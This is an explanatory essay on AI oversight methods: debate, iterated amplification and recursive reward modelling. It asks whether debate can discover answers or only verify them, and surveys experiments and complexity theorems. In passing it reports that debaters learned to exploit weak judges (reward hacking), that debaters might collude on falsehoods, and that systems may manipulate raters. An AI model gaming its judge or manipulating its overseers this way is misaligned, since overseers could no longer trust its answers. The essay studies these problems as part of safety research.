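# Verification and discovery in AI oversight: can debate find new answers, or only judge them?

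## Debate, amplification, and the difference between checking an answer and finding one

Debate is a method for training AI systems in which two of them argue over a question and a judge, usually a person, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate*. It is a form of scalable oversight, a family of methods that let a weaker overseer supervise AI systems on tasks the overseer cannot do or check alone. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper on the rules of debate, still counts it among the primary approaches.

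Suppose a judge receives two proofs, one sound and one containing a mistake, each thousands of pages long and in a branch of mathematics she has never studied. She could not have written either proof, and she cannot tell which is sound by reading them. Irving and colleagues work through a closely related case with a single long proof. One debater, Alice, claims that the proof is wrong and that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The other, Bob, replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. They narrow the dispute to one inference, which may contain words the judge does not know. If both debaters accept that a certain object is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are each unique, then she can conclude that the object is unique without knowing what a functor is. Alice cannot switch to a different line, because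 she committed at the start to the location of the first mistake.

Irving and colleagues expect this story to leave readers uneasy, and they treat whether real people can judge such inferences reliably as an empirical question. But even if people can, the judge has only chosen a sound proof that someone else had already written.

### Verification and discovery

Verification means deciding whether a proposed answer is correct, or which of several is best. Discovery means producing a correct or better answer that nobody had proposed. In the story, the judge verifies, while whoever wrote the sound proof made a discovery.

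People use "discovery" for tasks of very different difficulty, and much of the disagreement about debate depends on which task they have in mind. The easiest is selecting from a known list, as in a multiple-choice exam. A judge who can compare any two items can go through the list, keeping the winner of each comparison, so this kind of discovery is repeated verification.

Search is harder. The space of possible answers can be described in advance, but good answers are rare and the space is too large to go through. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle, which takes many trials to solve and almost no effort to check. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, use the graph theory problem of finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Known methods can take exponential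 time in the worst case, but a proposed trip is quick to check.

Invention produces a concept or approach that no one had previously considered. Before anyone had the idea of probability, no one could have listed it as a way to weigh evidence. Invention also makes checking harder. Irving and colleagues say that a judge may need to understand probabilistic reasoning before she can follow certain arguments, and they suspect that more advanced arguments could depend on methods of reasoning no human yet has.

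Surprise doesn't reliably show which of these has happened. Leike and colleagues cite Move 37, played by the Go program AlphaGo, as the kind of creative solution they want from machine learning, a move that no human would have recommended. But a Go board has 361 points, so anyone could have listed the legal moves beforehand, and AlphaGo's achievement was in searching through them.

Wei calls the gap between solving and checking the asymmetry of verification. Leike and colleagues build on a version of it, assuming that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. They make an exception for yes-or-no questions, where producing one of the two possible answers takes no effort but judging it may take as much work as solving the problem. They argue that the asymmetry returns if the user also asks for an explanation. It can also fail when an adversary supplies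 the thing to be checked. Anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program written by someone else will do so.

### Why people cannot simply rate the answers

The most direct way to supervise an AI system is to have people rate its outputs and then train the system to earn higher ratings. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, an account of OpenAI's debate research in 2019, compare this method to hiring a physicist and paying them according to how good their answers look to a layperson, which encourages lazy and incorrect answers. They also cite an agent in a three-dimensional simulator that learned the wrong behaviour because it looked right in the two-dimensional clip that the human evaluator saw.

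In a more recent fact-checking study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), paid online raters judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini model. The raters were right 75.1% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. An AI rater with a search engine reached 87.7%. The human raters came from a general pool, and better human raters had supplied the reference answers, so the human scores reflect typical raters rather than the limit of what people can do. On the 280 sentences where the AI rater was least confident, the human vote was still more accurate, at 71.3% against 60.5% for the AI. Handing those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and giving them search results and quoted evidence raised it to 91.3%.

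Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call a task "beyond human scale" if a single person can neither perform it nor understand it well enough to judge someone else's performance. Their examples include setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. Waiting for real-world results is too slow for training when, as with a transit system, it takes perhaps a decade to learn whether the design was good. Developers could use a quicker proxy, such as the satisfaction that users report, but a system trained to maximise it may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

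Irving and colleagues rank these levels of difficulty by analogy with computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. The class P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The analogy replaces the computer with the human overseer, treated as a fast procedure H that takes a question q and whatever else the AI systems supply, and returns true or false.

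| What the overseer can do | Formula | Complexity class | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | H(q) | P | Supervised learning |
| Check a proposed solution x | ∃x. H(q, x) | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| Judge x after hearing an objection y | ∃x ∀y. H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | Two-round debate |

The symbol ∃x means "there is some x such that", and ∀y means "for every y". Labelling a photograph belongs in the top row because a person can do it and a system can learn by copying. Making a simulated robot do a backflip belongs in the middle row because a person could not control the joints but can recognize a backflip. The bottom row is for solutions whose flaws are too subtle for the overseer to notice unless someone points them out. Each further round of objection and reply adds more quantifiers, and in theory a long enough debate with perfect players reaches PSPACE, a very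 large class of problems. Irving and colleagues present all this only as an analogy. The most important symbol here is ∃x, because it marks where somebody has to come up with a solution, and the formula contains no method for doing so.

### The rules of debate

The basic game has five steps.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
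4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains the other loses, and training pushes each to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge also needs instructions, and Irving and colleagues suggest telling it that the winner is "the agent who said the most useful true thing." In their plan, the debaters are copies of one neural network, which improves by training against itself (self-play). Their method relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If the claim holds, a debater does best by telling the truth convincingly, because its opponent will expose anything else. They leave it to experiments to determine whether the claim holds in a given setting.

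Debate's zero-sum reward gives each debater a reason to point out the other's errors. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but concluded that this would make matters worse. Because nobody has a prior definition of honesty to apply, the debaters could collude on false statements that sound consistent.

Once a debater has been trained, its users can stop after step 2 and take the opening answer without running the rest of the debate. The argument and the verdict serve to shape that answer during training, so whether debate can produce something new depends largely on where the opening answer comes from.

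### Iterated amplification

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) lists debate next to two other approaches to scalable oversight, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling. Both rely on AI systems that help a person.

In iterated amplification, a method from Christiano and colleagues, a person receives a question that is too hard for her. She thinks of useful subquestions one at a time, up to a fixed number, and copies of the current model answer them. She then composes an answer to the original question from the replies. The developers train the model to predict that final answer directly from the question, and copies of the improved model answer the subquestions in the next round.

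At the start the model answers at random, so the person is effectively working alone and the model learns only the simple answers she can give unaided. She can then use those answers to handle slightly harder questions by breaking them up, the model learns the new answers, and the process repeats. Even if ten copies of the model together do only 10% better than one, the model has something better than itself to imitate. The process uses no outside measure of a good answer, because the goal is implicit in how the person divides the question and combines the results.

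In one of the toy problems that Christiano and colleagues used, a rule sends each of 64 items to another item, and the question is where a given item ends up after, say, 40 applications of the rule. This can be split into two questions, where the item is after 20 applications and where another 20 would take it from there. The answers of a model that can handle 20 applications can therefore be used to train it to handle 40. On five tasks of this sort, the method worked almost as fast as training on the true answers. It needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples. However, a hand-written algorithm took the place of the person, so the experiments leave open whether people can break up real problems in this way.

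In the toy problem, the final answer is new, since no one proposed it and it came from combining the parts. The paper's main realistic example uses cooperation to verify answers instead. Christiano and colleagues list designing a transit system among the tasks beyond human scale, but in the case they work out in detail, they start with two finished designs and decide which is better by answering subquestions about usefulness, cost and risk.

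### Recursive reward modelling

Leike and colleagues apply the help at a different point. In ordinary reward modelling, a person gives feedback on outcomes, a model learns to predict that feedback, and its predictions serve as the reward for training an agent. Recursive reward modelling repeats this in stages. Developers first train an agent on a task narrow enough for the person to evaluate alone. That agent then helps the person evaluate a second agent's work on a broader task, the second helps with a third, and so on.

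Their example is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take the user far too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each job is simpler than writing a novel. The user combines the reports into a judgement, which is used to train the agent. The assistants have to cover every aspect of the novel, because the agent may do anything with an aspect that none of them examines. The talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* argues for this kind of help with software, because it is much easier to judge whether something is a bug after another model has pointed to it than to find the bug.

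Leike and colleagues regard recursive reward modelling as a form of iterated amplification that learns from rewards instead of imitation. The toy experiments on amplification combine the results of subtasks into an answer, while recursive reward modelling combines them into an evaluation of the agent's work. An agent writing a novel, for example, still has to find the plot by trial and error, using rewards as feedback.

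Harth (2020), in *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate*, relates amplification to debate using a tree, with the hard question at the top and progressively easier subquestions below. In amplification, a person has to work out how to divide each question. In debate, the debaters choose a single path down the tree, towards the point where the argument looks weakest, so the person only has to judge what is at the bottom. Both methods assume factored cognition, the idea that hard questions break down into easier ones in this way.

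### The disputed question

Debate can be defined so that the debaters choose their own answers, as in the 2018 rules, or so that they only defend answers they are given. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, describe standard debate as a game in which the judge "must always adjudicate a disagreement." In their mathematical version, two AI experts start with different answers from a finite set, one of which is correct, and neither may switch, so no third answer can emerge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) likewise starts with an answer that a stronger model has already given and examines whether a debate helps a weaker judge reward it correctly. On the view that debate can only judge answers, new ones have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from cooperative decomposition, in which helpers answer parts of a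 question, someone combines the results, and nobody is rewarded for another's failure.

The opposing view is that the search for answers happens during training, driven by the pressure to win. Irving and colleagues imagine asking two debaters where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. If the judge can rank any two destinations, Alice loses whenever Bob can name a better place, so her only safe opening is the best destination. Two rounds are enough, and the judge never has to see a list of destinations. AlphaZero learned to play Go at a superhuman level under similar pressure, by playing against itself with only the rules of the game to decide who had won.

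The holiday argument assumes perfect play. Bob can defeat a mediocre suggestion such as Alaska only if he has a better one to offer. If neither copy of the network comes up with Bali, Alaska wins.

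## Where the answers in a debate come from

Irving and colleagues let debaters choose from a very wide range of opening answers, since any sentence of moderate length is allowed. If the question calls for a longer answer, such as a 100-page summary of how well quantitative easing works, each debater still picks its full response at the start, then shows the judge small parts of either document as the dispute requires. If the system controls a robot, each action gets its own debate. In every case the debaters argue over existing answers and cannot improve them during the debate.

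The answer therefore comes from the neural network's response to the question. Arguing shapes that response during training, and could also influence it afterwards if a debater debated itself before answering. Irving and colleagues think it plausible that strong enough models would look for objections to their own ideas even if nobody trained them to. Such a model could drop a weak idea before committing to it, but it would still need another idea to replace it.

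### The holiday question

In the holiday example, the judge first prefers Bob's answer, Bali, because it sounds warmer than Alice's answer, Alaska. Alice then objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, which puts Alaska ahead. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and Bali leads again. The debate continues until one debater resigns, believing that no further statement would change the judge's mind. The judge's confidence is a poor guide to when to stop, because she may have felt sure of Bali before anyone mentioned passports.

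The judge has now learned something about passports, but she is still choosing between Alaska and Bali. Suppose that Alice, instead of raising the passport, had said, "Wait, no...Hawaii!" Hawaii is warm and in the United States, so it might well be a better choice than either. Irving and colleagues say that Bob should win anyway, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska and a debater who switches has admitted defeat. The judge would therefore pick Bali, even though two friends planning a trip would probably end up in Hawaii.

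Irving and colleagues measured how much harder it is to lie under the rule against switching. In their experiment, two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, an image classifier that saw only those pixels. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In debates over six pixels, the honest program won 88.9% of the time if its opponent had to name a false digit at the start, and 74.4% if its opponent could win with any wrong digit. With four pixels, the honest program won 85.2% of the time with the commitment and 59.7% without it.

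The same commitment prevents a debater from switching to a better answer it thinks of halfway through. Irving and colleagues accept this because they are interested in play at the end of training, when both debaters should already be using the best arguments. A debater that thinks of Hawaii too late loses the current game and benefits from the idea only if training leads it to open with Hawaii in a later one.

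Irving and colleagues also use the holiday question to compare debate with amplification. A person who can only compare two destinations at a time could find the best of 1,024 by running a knockout tournament, which takes ten levels of subquestions. In a two-round debate between perfect debaters, the judge doesn't have to do that work, but the debaters still have to find the best destination themselves.

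### Answers as a fixed set

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) describes debate as a mathematical game. The model starts with any set of possible answers. For each question q, the designer of the debate chooses the legal answers, written A(q). A function τ gives each answer's distance from the truth, which is zero for a correct answer.

1. Both debaters see the question and the true state of the world.
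2. They pick answers a₁ and a₂ from A(q) at the same moment.
3. They take turns making arguments until the debate ends.
4. The judge carries out one check on the world, such as comparing the menus of two restaurants.
5. Each debater receives a score between −1 and 1, and the two scores add up to zero.
6. The answer with the higher score becomes the outcome, and its distance from the truth is the "debate error".

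Kovařík and Carey split this game into an answering phase (step 2) and an argumentation phase (step 3). Once both answers are fixed, the argumentation phase is a zero-sum game in which each side sees every move, so best play by both sides always leads to the same expected score. A debater who knows this score for each pair of answers can choose an answer from a table of scores, without working through the argument.

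To see what this means for the holiday question, suppose that after a full debate the judge would prefer Hawaii to Bali and Bali to Alaska. Alice's scores would be:

| Alice's answer | Bob answers Alaska | Bob answers Bali | Bob answers Hawaii |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Bali | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Hawaii | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Hawaii never loses, so both debaters choose it. If Hawaii is missing from A(q), the last row and column disappear, and both debaters choose Bali for the same reason. The remaining scores don't show that a better answer exists.

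The set of answers can be as narrow as "yes" and "no" or as wide as every text the debaters might write. Either way, a debater in this model can pick any answer in the set without effort. Kovařík and Carey mention possible extensions, including one where a debater sees the other's answer before choosing its own, as Bob does in the holiday story, and one where the debaters have incomplete information about the world. Incomplete information would cover a debater that is wrong about the weather in Hawaii, but modelling a debater that never thinks of Hawaii would require a limit on which answers it can reach. The model was built to study when the truth wins, which doesn't require modelling how anyone finds it.

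### Experiments with two supplied answers

Most of the early experiments on debate assigned each debater an answer to defend. This departs from the rules Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, which don't require anyone to lie. They still recommended assigning answers in experiments because human debaters may prefer to tell the truth whatever the incentives, so researchers learn more by making one of them lie. If the honest debater can beat any liar, then honesty is the best strategy, and a system trained to play well should learn it.

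*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 19 people, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading test based on long texts, and concerned science fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. The researchers chose questions that most readers got wrong with 45 seconds to look at the story but all got right with unlimited time. QuALITY supplies four answers to each question. The researchers kept the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and assigned them to the debaters at random. Each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation that the software marked as genuine. The judge decided when to stop and lost a few points for every extra round.

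The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single adviser who has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer to defend. Judges were more accurate in debates, which were also shorter, at 68% of the length of consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the researchers found no difference between debate and consultancy.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues got better results from large language models (LLMs) in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They used the same reading test and again supplied the correct answer and the best wrong one. Their debaters had three rounds and a tool that verified quotations. The table shows how often the judges in each study chose the correct answer.

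| Study | Debaters | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 50% (chance) | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | LLMs | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | LLMs | LLMs | 48% | 54% | 76% |

These are good results for verification. The judges had not read the stories, yet a debate between two people or programs they had no reason to trust usually led them to the right choice. But they could choose correctly only because one of the two options was always correct, and the percentages measure how often they picked it.

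The debaters in these experiments did have to search for evidence. A debater who knows the right answer still has to find the passage in the story that proves it, and many debates failed at this step. In the human debates, Michael and colleagues found that the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence in 46% of the cases where the judge was wrong. Khan and colleagues found that the most common cause of error was a weak case for the correct answer, usually because the debater had chosen poor quotations.

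Khan and colleagues then varied how persuasive the debaters were. For the strongest debaters, the model wrote 16 versions of each argument and a second model picked the one most likely to convince the judge. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. In consultancy, judges became less accurate, because persuasiveness helped advisers more when they were defending the wrong answer. The finding supports the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least where the debaters can quote from a text. However, all 16 versions argued for the same supplied answer, so the selection improved only the argument.

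People judged more accurately than LLMs in every setup Khan and colleagues tested. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a similar contrast. The study separated judges who began with mistaken beliefs from those who did not.

### Letting the AI choose which answer to defend

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) extended the tests to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. They took the questions from existing datasets and reduced each one to two options, generally the correct answer and a randomly chosen wrong one. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for the answers, and the judges were models of equal or lower ability.

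Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. Compared with having the judge answer alone, debate helped all the judges except the weakest when the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. When the debaters and the judge had the same information, debate helped little or not at all. On text questions of this second kind, it helped GPT-3.5, made no statistically significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made the weakest judge do worse. Much of debate's success on QuALITY may therefore have come from debaters passing on information that the judge lacked.

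In these main tests, the researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend. They also reported "open" versions, in which the AI chooses. In open debate, one debater, the protagonist, defends the answer that the same model gives when asked directly, and the other debater defends the remaining answer. Kenton and colleagues reused their existing debates for this and treated whichever debater had the model's preferred answer as the protagonist. The model therefore chose only between the two answers in the dataset.

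The model chose the correct option in 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of text questions without one, and 71% of questions with images. The judge's verdicts in the remaining cases matter for training. In open consultancy, the judge was about as likely to accept the adviser's answer when it was wrong as when it was right, so training on those verdicts could reinforce the model's mistakes. In open debate, the judge rejected wrong choices much more often, but was somewhat less accurate when the model's choice was right.

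This is the best evidence from the period that an opponent protects against errors a model makes by itself. But the opponent had a great deal of help from the dataset. Whenever the protagonist chose the wrong option, which happened in 29% of the image questions, its opponent automatically received the correct one. On an open-ended question, the opponent would have to work out the correct answer alone, and in these debates it was the same model that had just got the question wrong. Kenton and colleagues suggest a future version in which both debaters choose freely and may agree. That would match the 2018 rules more closely, but with only two options, the debaters would still be given the correct answer as one of them.

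### Debaters that write their own answers

Michael (2024), one of the researchers, made a related complaint in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. He said that the experiments had made supervisors more accurate, whereas the aim was to train more accurate models. He added that researchers had barely studied how a judge should choose between two wrong answers so that the model still improves. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) also separates the problem of teaching a model to produce correct answers from the problem of checking that it does so, and argues that work on scalable oversight should centre on learning.

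In two experiments from 2026, the models had to produce the answers themselves. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model, the proposer, writes a solution to a problem. A second, the critic, says whether it agrees and argues its case, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is correct. The researchers used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to work out a rule and produce a grid that exactly matches a hidden one. Working alone, the stronger models solved between 60.5% and 73.7% of the problems, so many of the debates probably contained no correct solution.

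The researchers tried five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. In three, the critic improved the judge's score by about 14 to 16 percentage points over consultancy, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. The main change was that the judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. The critic did not help in the other two pairings, where it was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

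These debates are much closer to how people would want to use debate, because nobody knows in advance whether the solution works. But the critic never offers a solution. If the critic exposes a fault in the proposer's program, the judge correctly rejects the program, and the problem remains unsolved. The experiment involved no training, so it couldn't show whether the proposer would have done better next time.

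A later Google DeepMind experiment, also led by Kenton, included the training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one Gemini model to play both roles in debates about problems like those in American high-school mathematics competitions. As Alice, the model wrote a full solution. As Bob, it wrote a short critique arguing that the solution was wrong. A weaker model then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

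Before training, the model was slightly less accurate than the judge, which solved 66.7% of the test problems on its own. Training with debate raised the model's accuracy to a peak of 74.7%, even though its only reward came from the debate and it was never shown the correct answers. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. Only part of the gain from debate came from the critic, since the same model reached 72.6% when the judge scored its solutions without one. The critic helped more by keeping accuracy near its peak as training went on, when it otherwise fell.

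The experiment also shows how easily checking an answer can turn into solving the problem. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and a solution with a faulty step can still end in the right number. So even after Bob pointed out a flaw, he and the judge might have had to solve the problem themselves to know whether Alice should lose. Kenton and colleagues say this removes some of the advantage debate has in theory, where finding one false step is enough.

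It is less clear that the model discovered anything. All the problems had known answers, so the solutions were at most new to the model. Average accuracy can also rise either because a model solves problems it never could before or because it more reliably solves problems it could already solve on some attempts. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites a similar training experiment by Wells and colleagues, which also raised accuracy in mathematics, although the debaters learned to exploit the judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, the model in that experiment could already solve most of the problems at the start, and they think this is why its developers restricted the length of its reasoning. Gains from such a starting point may largely come from recovering an ability the model already had.

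The holiday argument depends on Bob beating a mediocre answer by naming a better one, but neither of the two experiments described in detail here includes that move. Their critics win by showing that an answer is wrong, which gives the proposer a reason to avoid errors but no alternative to try. The DeepMind team did test a simple form of competition, in which the judge chose between two of the model's solutions shown side by side, with no debate. The model learned to exploit the judge even faster than when the judge scored one solution at a time, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness.

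## What the complexity theorems about debate guarantee

The experiments measured how debate worked with particular models and judges. Researchers have also proved theorems about what debate could achieve with ideal players. These theorems are the main theoretical reason to think a weak judge could supervise much stronger debaters. Each one assumes something about who finds the answer and how much computation that takes.

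### The PSPACE theorem

Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge and a debate of polynomial length that the correct side wins if both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the calculation takes. Examples include determining who wins a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play and predicting the state of a simulated physical system after exponentially many steps.

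The proof extends the formulas for one and two rounds of debate. With more rounds, the formula becomes

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …)

Each ∃ is a turn for Alice and each ∀ is a turn for Bob. The formula is true if Alice can choose an opening statement, and then a response to each of Bob's replies, so that the judge H ends up agreeing with her whatever Bob says. A standard result in complexity theory is that every PSPACE problem can be written as a formula of this form. The debater defending the true answer, Alice if it is yes and Bob if it is no, has a good reply to everything the other can say.

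Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. A computer can quickly test whether one number is prime, but there are 2ⁿ numbers with up to n binary digits, far too many for the judge to test. For a small example, suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and her two figures must add up to seven, so at least one is wrong. Bob challenges a wrong figure, and Alice then splits that half in the same way.

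| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's figures for the halves | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 for 14, 1 for 15 | 15 |

The judge checks that the figures add up, tests the number 15, finds that it is 3 × 5, and rules against Alice. Four rounds are enough for 16 numbers, and 200 rounds would be enough for 2²⁰⁰ numbers. If Alice had said six and answered truthfully throughout, Bob would have had no false claim to challenge.

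The debaters' work is much harder. Alice needs the exact count to open with the right answer, and Bob needs exact counts to know which half to challenge. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps for numbers of n binary digits, so with 200 digits each debater would need about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, more than any computer could carry out. This doesn't affect the theorem, because Irving and colleagues allow the debaters "arbitrary computational power". A debater with unlimited power can find a winning statement by trying every possible one, so in the holiday example Bob would always think of Bali.

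Irving and colleagues don't expect practical machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. They conclude that, in theory, the judge need not limit a system, and that the limits could instead be the models' capacity and people's ability to train them. The theorem also assumes that the debaters can predict the judge's rulings, which real debaters would have to learn to do. It doesn't show that competition is better than cooperation, since iterated amplification reaches the same complexity class under similar idealised assumptions.

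### Building a solution from yes-or-no answers

The theorem is about decision problems, which have yes-or-no answers. In a search problem, the task is to find a solution. For example, "Does this network have a round trip that visits every point exactly once?" is a decision problem, and "Find such a trip" is the matching search problem.

Sometimes a series of yes-or-no answers adds up to a solution. Take three variables, each either true or false, and the formula

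(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃) and (not x₂ or not x₃)

The task is to choose values that make the whole formula true. Someone with access to reliable yes-or-no answers could ask:

1. Can the formula be true at all? Yes.
2. Can it be true if x₁ is true? Yes.
3. Can it be true if x₁ and x₂ are both true? No, so x₂ must be false.
4. Can it be true if x₁ is true, x₂ is false and x₃ is true? Yes.

The solution is x₁ true, x₂ false and x₃ true, and the person asking never had to guess it. A formula with 300 variables would take at most 301 questions, even though it has more possible assignments than there are atoms in the observable universe.

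Developers could hold a debate on each question and combine the verdicts into a solution that neither debater had stated, but one of the debaters would probably need to have found that solution already. The obvious way for Alice to defend her first "yes" is to show the judge an assignment that makes the formula true, which the judge can easily check. If she can do that, she already has the whole solution, and the remaining debates only repeat it one variable at a time. If neither debater has found an assignment, a debater who answers "no" will win, because the opponent has nothing to show the judge.

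Alice could instead state how many assignments make the formula true and defend that number as in the prime-counting debate. That doesn't avoid the search, because counting solutions is at least as hard as finding one. Anyone who could count them could find one by setting x₁ to a value that leaves at least one solution, then doing the same for each remaining variable in turn.

### When knowing the answer is not enough

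The formula problem is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in NP. For every NP-complete problem, a fast way to answer the yes-or-no questions would also give a fast way to find solutions. *The Complexity of Decision versus Search* (Bellare and Goldwasser, 1994) gives evidence that this is not true of every problem in NP.

Finding a number's factors seems harder than knowing they exist. Fast tests can show that a large number has factors without revealing them, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors of every large number. A debater could still convince the judge that the factors exist by running the test. Bellare and Goldwasser looked for problems where every kind of proof that the answer is "yes" is hard to find, even for someone who can always tell whether the answer is yes or no. They proved that NP contains such a problem if deterministic and non-deterministic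 double-exponential time are different. Roughly, this means that some problems whose solutions a computer can check in double-exponential time take longer than that to solve. Nobody has proved this assumption, and a proof would also show that P and NP are different.

Bellare and Goldwasser then proved, under a similar assumption, that a conversation with the judge would not help for some problems in NP. A prover who could instantly tell whether the answer was yes or no would still have no efficient way to convince the judge of a "yes".

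Bellare and Goldwasser's candidate for a natural example asks whether a number x is a square modulo N, meaning the remainder left when some perfect square is divided by N. To prove that x is not a square modulo N, a prover only needs to be able to tell squares modulo N from other numbers. The judge secretly flips a coin and sends either a random square modulo N or x times one, and the prover says which it was. If x were a square modulo N, the two messages would look alike and the prover could only guess. But every known way of proving that x is a square modulo N, for general N, requires being able to factor N. Bellare and Goldwasser studied a single prover with no opponent, so their theorem doesn't directly apply to debate, but it does show that a debater's ability to judge an answer correctly may not be enough to produce the evidence for it.

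### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, dropped the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. They start with a procedure that solves the problem in T steps, some of which call for human judgement. In their basic result, the honest debater needs about T log T steps, and the judge consults people a fixed number of times, regardless of T. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

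In the simplest version, Alice says what state the procedure should be in at its halfway point. Bob says which half contains a mistake, and they keep halving until only one step remains for the judge to check. A procedure with a million steps takes about 20 halvings. Bob can find the mistake because he can run the same procedure himself, which he couldn't realistically do in the prime-counting debate. In another version, Alice writes out every step and Bob points to the one he thinks is wrong.

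Human judgements vary, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also designed a version for uncertain answers. In their example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn and writes a plan for reviewing the evidence. The plan excludes studies with clear methodological flaws and keeps only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks. Alice carries out the plan. When she excludes a study, she also predicts what share of people would call it flawed, for example three quarters. If Bob disagrees, he stops the debate and human raters assess that study. Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to her prediction.

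The number of human judgements this version needs grows with K², where K measures how sensitive the final result is to small shifts in human opinion. If the probability of each human answer changes by at most some amount, the probability of the final result changes by less than K times that amount. The method therefore saves effort only when K is much smaller than the square root of T. The honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes this more reliable.

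In the caffeine example, the researcher wrote the plan. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider a researcher who just asks the question and leaves Alice to propose a plan, justify it and carry it out. This is the closest their theorems come to discovery. The plan and its justification serve as a witness, the term in complexity theory for a solution that someone can check. But the theorem limits the honest debater's work only "given a witness", so the limit doesn't cover the work of coming up with the plan. The witness must also come with an argument that people could check in full if they had enough time.

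Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that their yes-or-no results extend to search problems through standard reductions, like the series of questions about the three variables. Finding one solution this way would take roughly one debate for each of its binary digits. Naik, Regan and Sivakumar found that a much more efficient method is unlikely for the formula problem. If someone with instant yes-or-no answers could find a solution in only slightly longer than linear time, every problem in NP would have an algorithm only moderately slower than polynomial time.

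A single AI system can also prove to a judge, without a debate, that it has carried out a computation correctly. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives protocols for this. Earlier single-prover theorems needed a precise mathematical description of every step, which nobody can write for human judgement. The new protocols allow steps that rely on human judgement, provided the computation's result stays the same when a small share of the human answers change. The judge can then spot-check those answers. If the result can tolerate changes to 1% of them, one version of the protocol needs on the order of 100 checks, however many answers there are. The judge still needs a description of the computation, and the paper leaves open how to verify "tasks that we don't know how to do".

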